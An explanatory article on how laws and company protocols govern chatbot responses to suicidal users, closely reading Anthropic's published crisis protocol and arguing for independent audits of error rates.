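- The UK's Online Safety Act requires services within its scope to keep content that encourages suicide or self-harm away from children. As Ofcom read the Act in February 2026, many chatbots that talk to only one user were outside it.
- The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age or disability to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026 it has also required chatbots to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious.
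- Australia's online safety codes have required companion chatbots since March 2026 to keep minors away from sexual content and material that promotes suicide or self-harm.

None of these rules sets a minimum standard for a chatbot's replies to suicidal adults. A company could comply with California's law by publishing a protocol that its chatbot often fails to follow, unless someone sues over the failures.

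### Anthropic's protocol, read closely

Anthropic's published protocol is a good example of what such a law can produce. It doesn't cite SB 243, but it covers similar ground, down to a warning that the service may not suit some minors. Its main commitments differ in how far outsiders can check them:

| Commitment | What an outsider can check | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Show a crisis banner on Claude.ai | Whether it appears in test chats | The share of relevant chats it misses |
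| Train Claude to respond with empathy and refer people to human help | How Claude replies in test chats | A definition of an acceptable reply, and a target |
| Regularly evaluate the detection systems | Nothing directly | Dates, recall and precision |
| Follow internal procedures when users or third parties report a concern | Nothing directly | Who decides, how fast, and what they may do |

The protocol's promise of automatic detection covers only Anthropic's consumer application, not other companies' apps that use Claude.

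The protocol is also unclear about whether the banner appears when a user is worried about someone else. The section on detection includes people seeking advice on helping a third party in distress, but the section on the banner provides for it only in cases of users' own suicidal thoughts and fiction centred on suicide. Testing could quickly show what happens in practice, but the protocol should state it.

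Anthropic uses the phrase "evidence-based" five times without citing a study. The vaguest use is its promise of evidence-based methods for judging how specific and imminent the risk of suicide is in cases that reach staff through reports. Staff can reasonably ask whether someone has a plan for tonight, but decades of research have found no reliable way to predict who will act. The protocol should therefore name the method and say what happens to people whom staff judge to be at lower risk. It also doesn't mention emergency services.

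The protocol has no date or version number, so a reader can't tell which rules applied at the time of a given conversation. That could matter a lot in a case like Raine, where the two sides dispute what changed and when. Anthropic publishes test scores elsewhere, and the protocol links to some of them. But the protocol sets no minimum scores, so the company could keep every commitment while its detection got worse.

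### Demands for audits, and the objections

After OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, Tech Justice Law's director, Meetali Jain, asked the company to explain how it would put its safeguards into practice and to commit to independent testing. She argued that without this, nobody can hold companies to their word, according to *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens* (So, 2026). Brendan Bouffard of Fairplay complained more specifically that the teen version didn't restrict long-term memory by default, a setting an auditor could check in minutes.

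O'Brien and Ortutay report that after the Raines sued, Imran Ahmed, who heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, called for "independently verified guardrails" that OpenAI proves to work, and for a halt to ChatGPT's spread in schools until then. Proof is a very high standard, because even 1,000 tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 0.2 per cent. A regulator could instead set a maximum failure rate on a fixed set of conversations and have someone outside the company run the test.

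OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgement while the cases continue, saying that initial filings often leave out many of the circumstances. That is fair advice about who was responsible for a death, but it doesn't justify withholding error rates for the whole product, which don't depend on the facts of any one case.

Developers have stronger objections to releasing conversations and detailed rules, because the chats are private and the rules may contain dangerous information. An audit can largely avoid both problems if a few vetted people read the rules and a sample of chats in confidence and publish only the results. The auditor would need the final say over what to publish, but Anthropic kept that for itself in its 2026 pilot with outside researchers.
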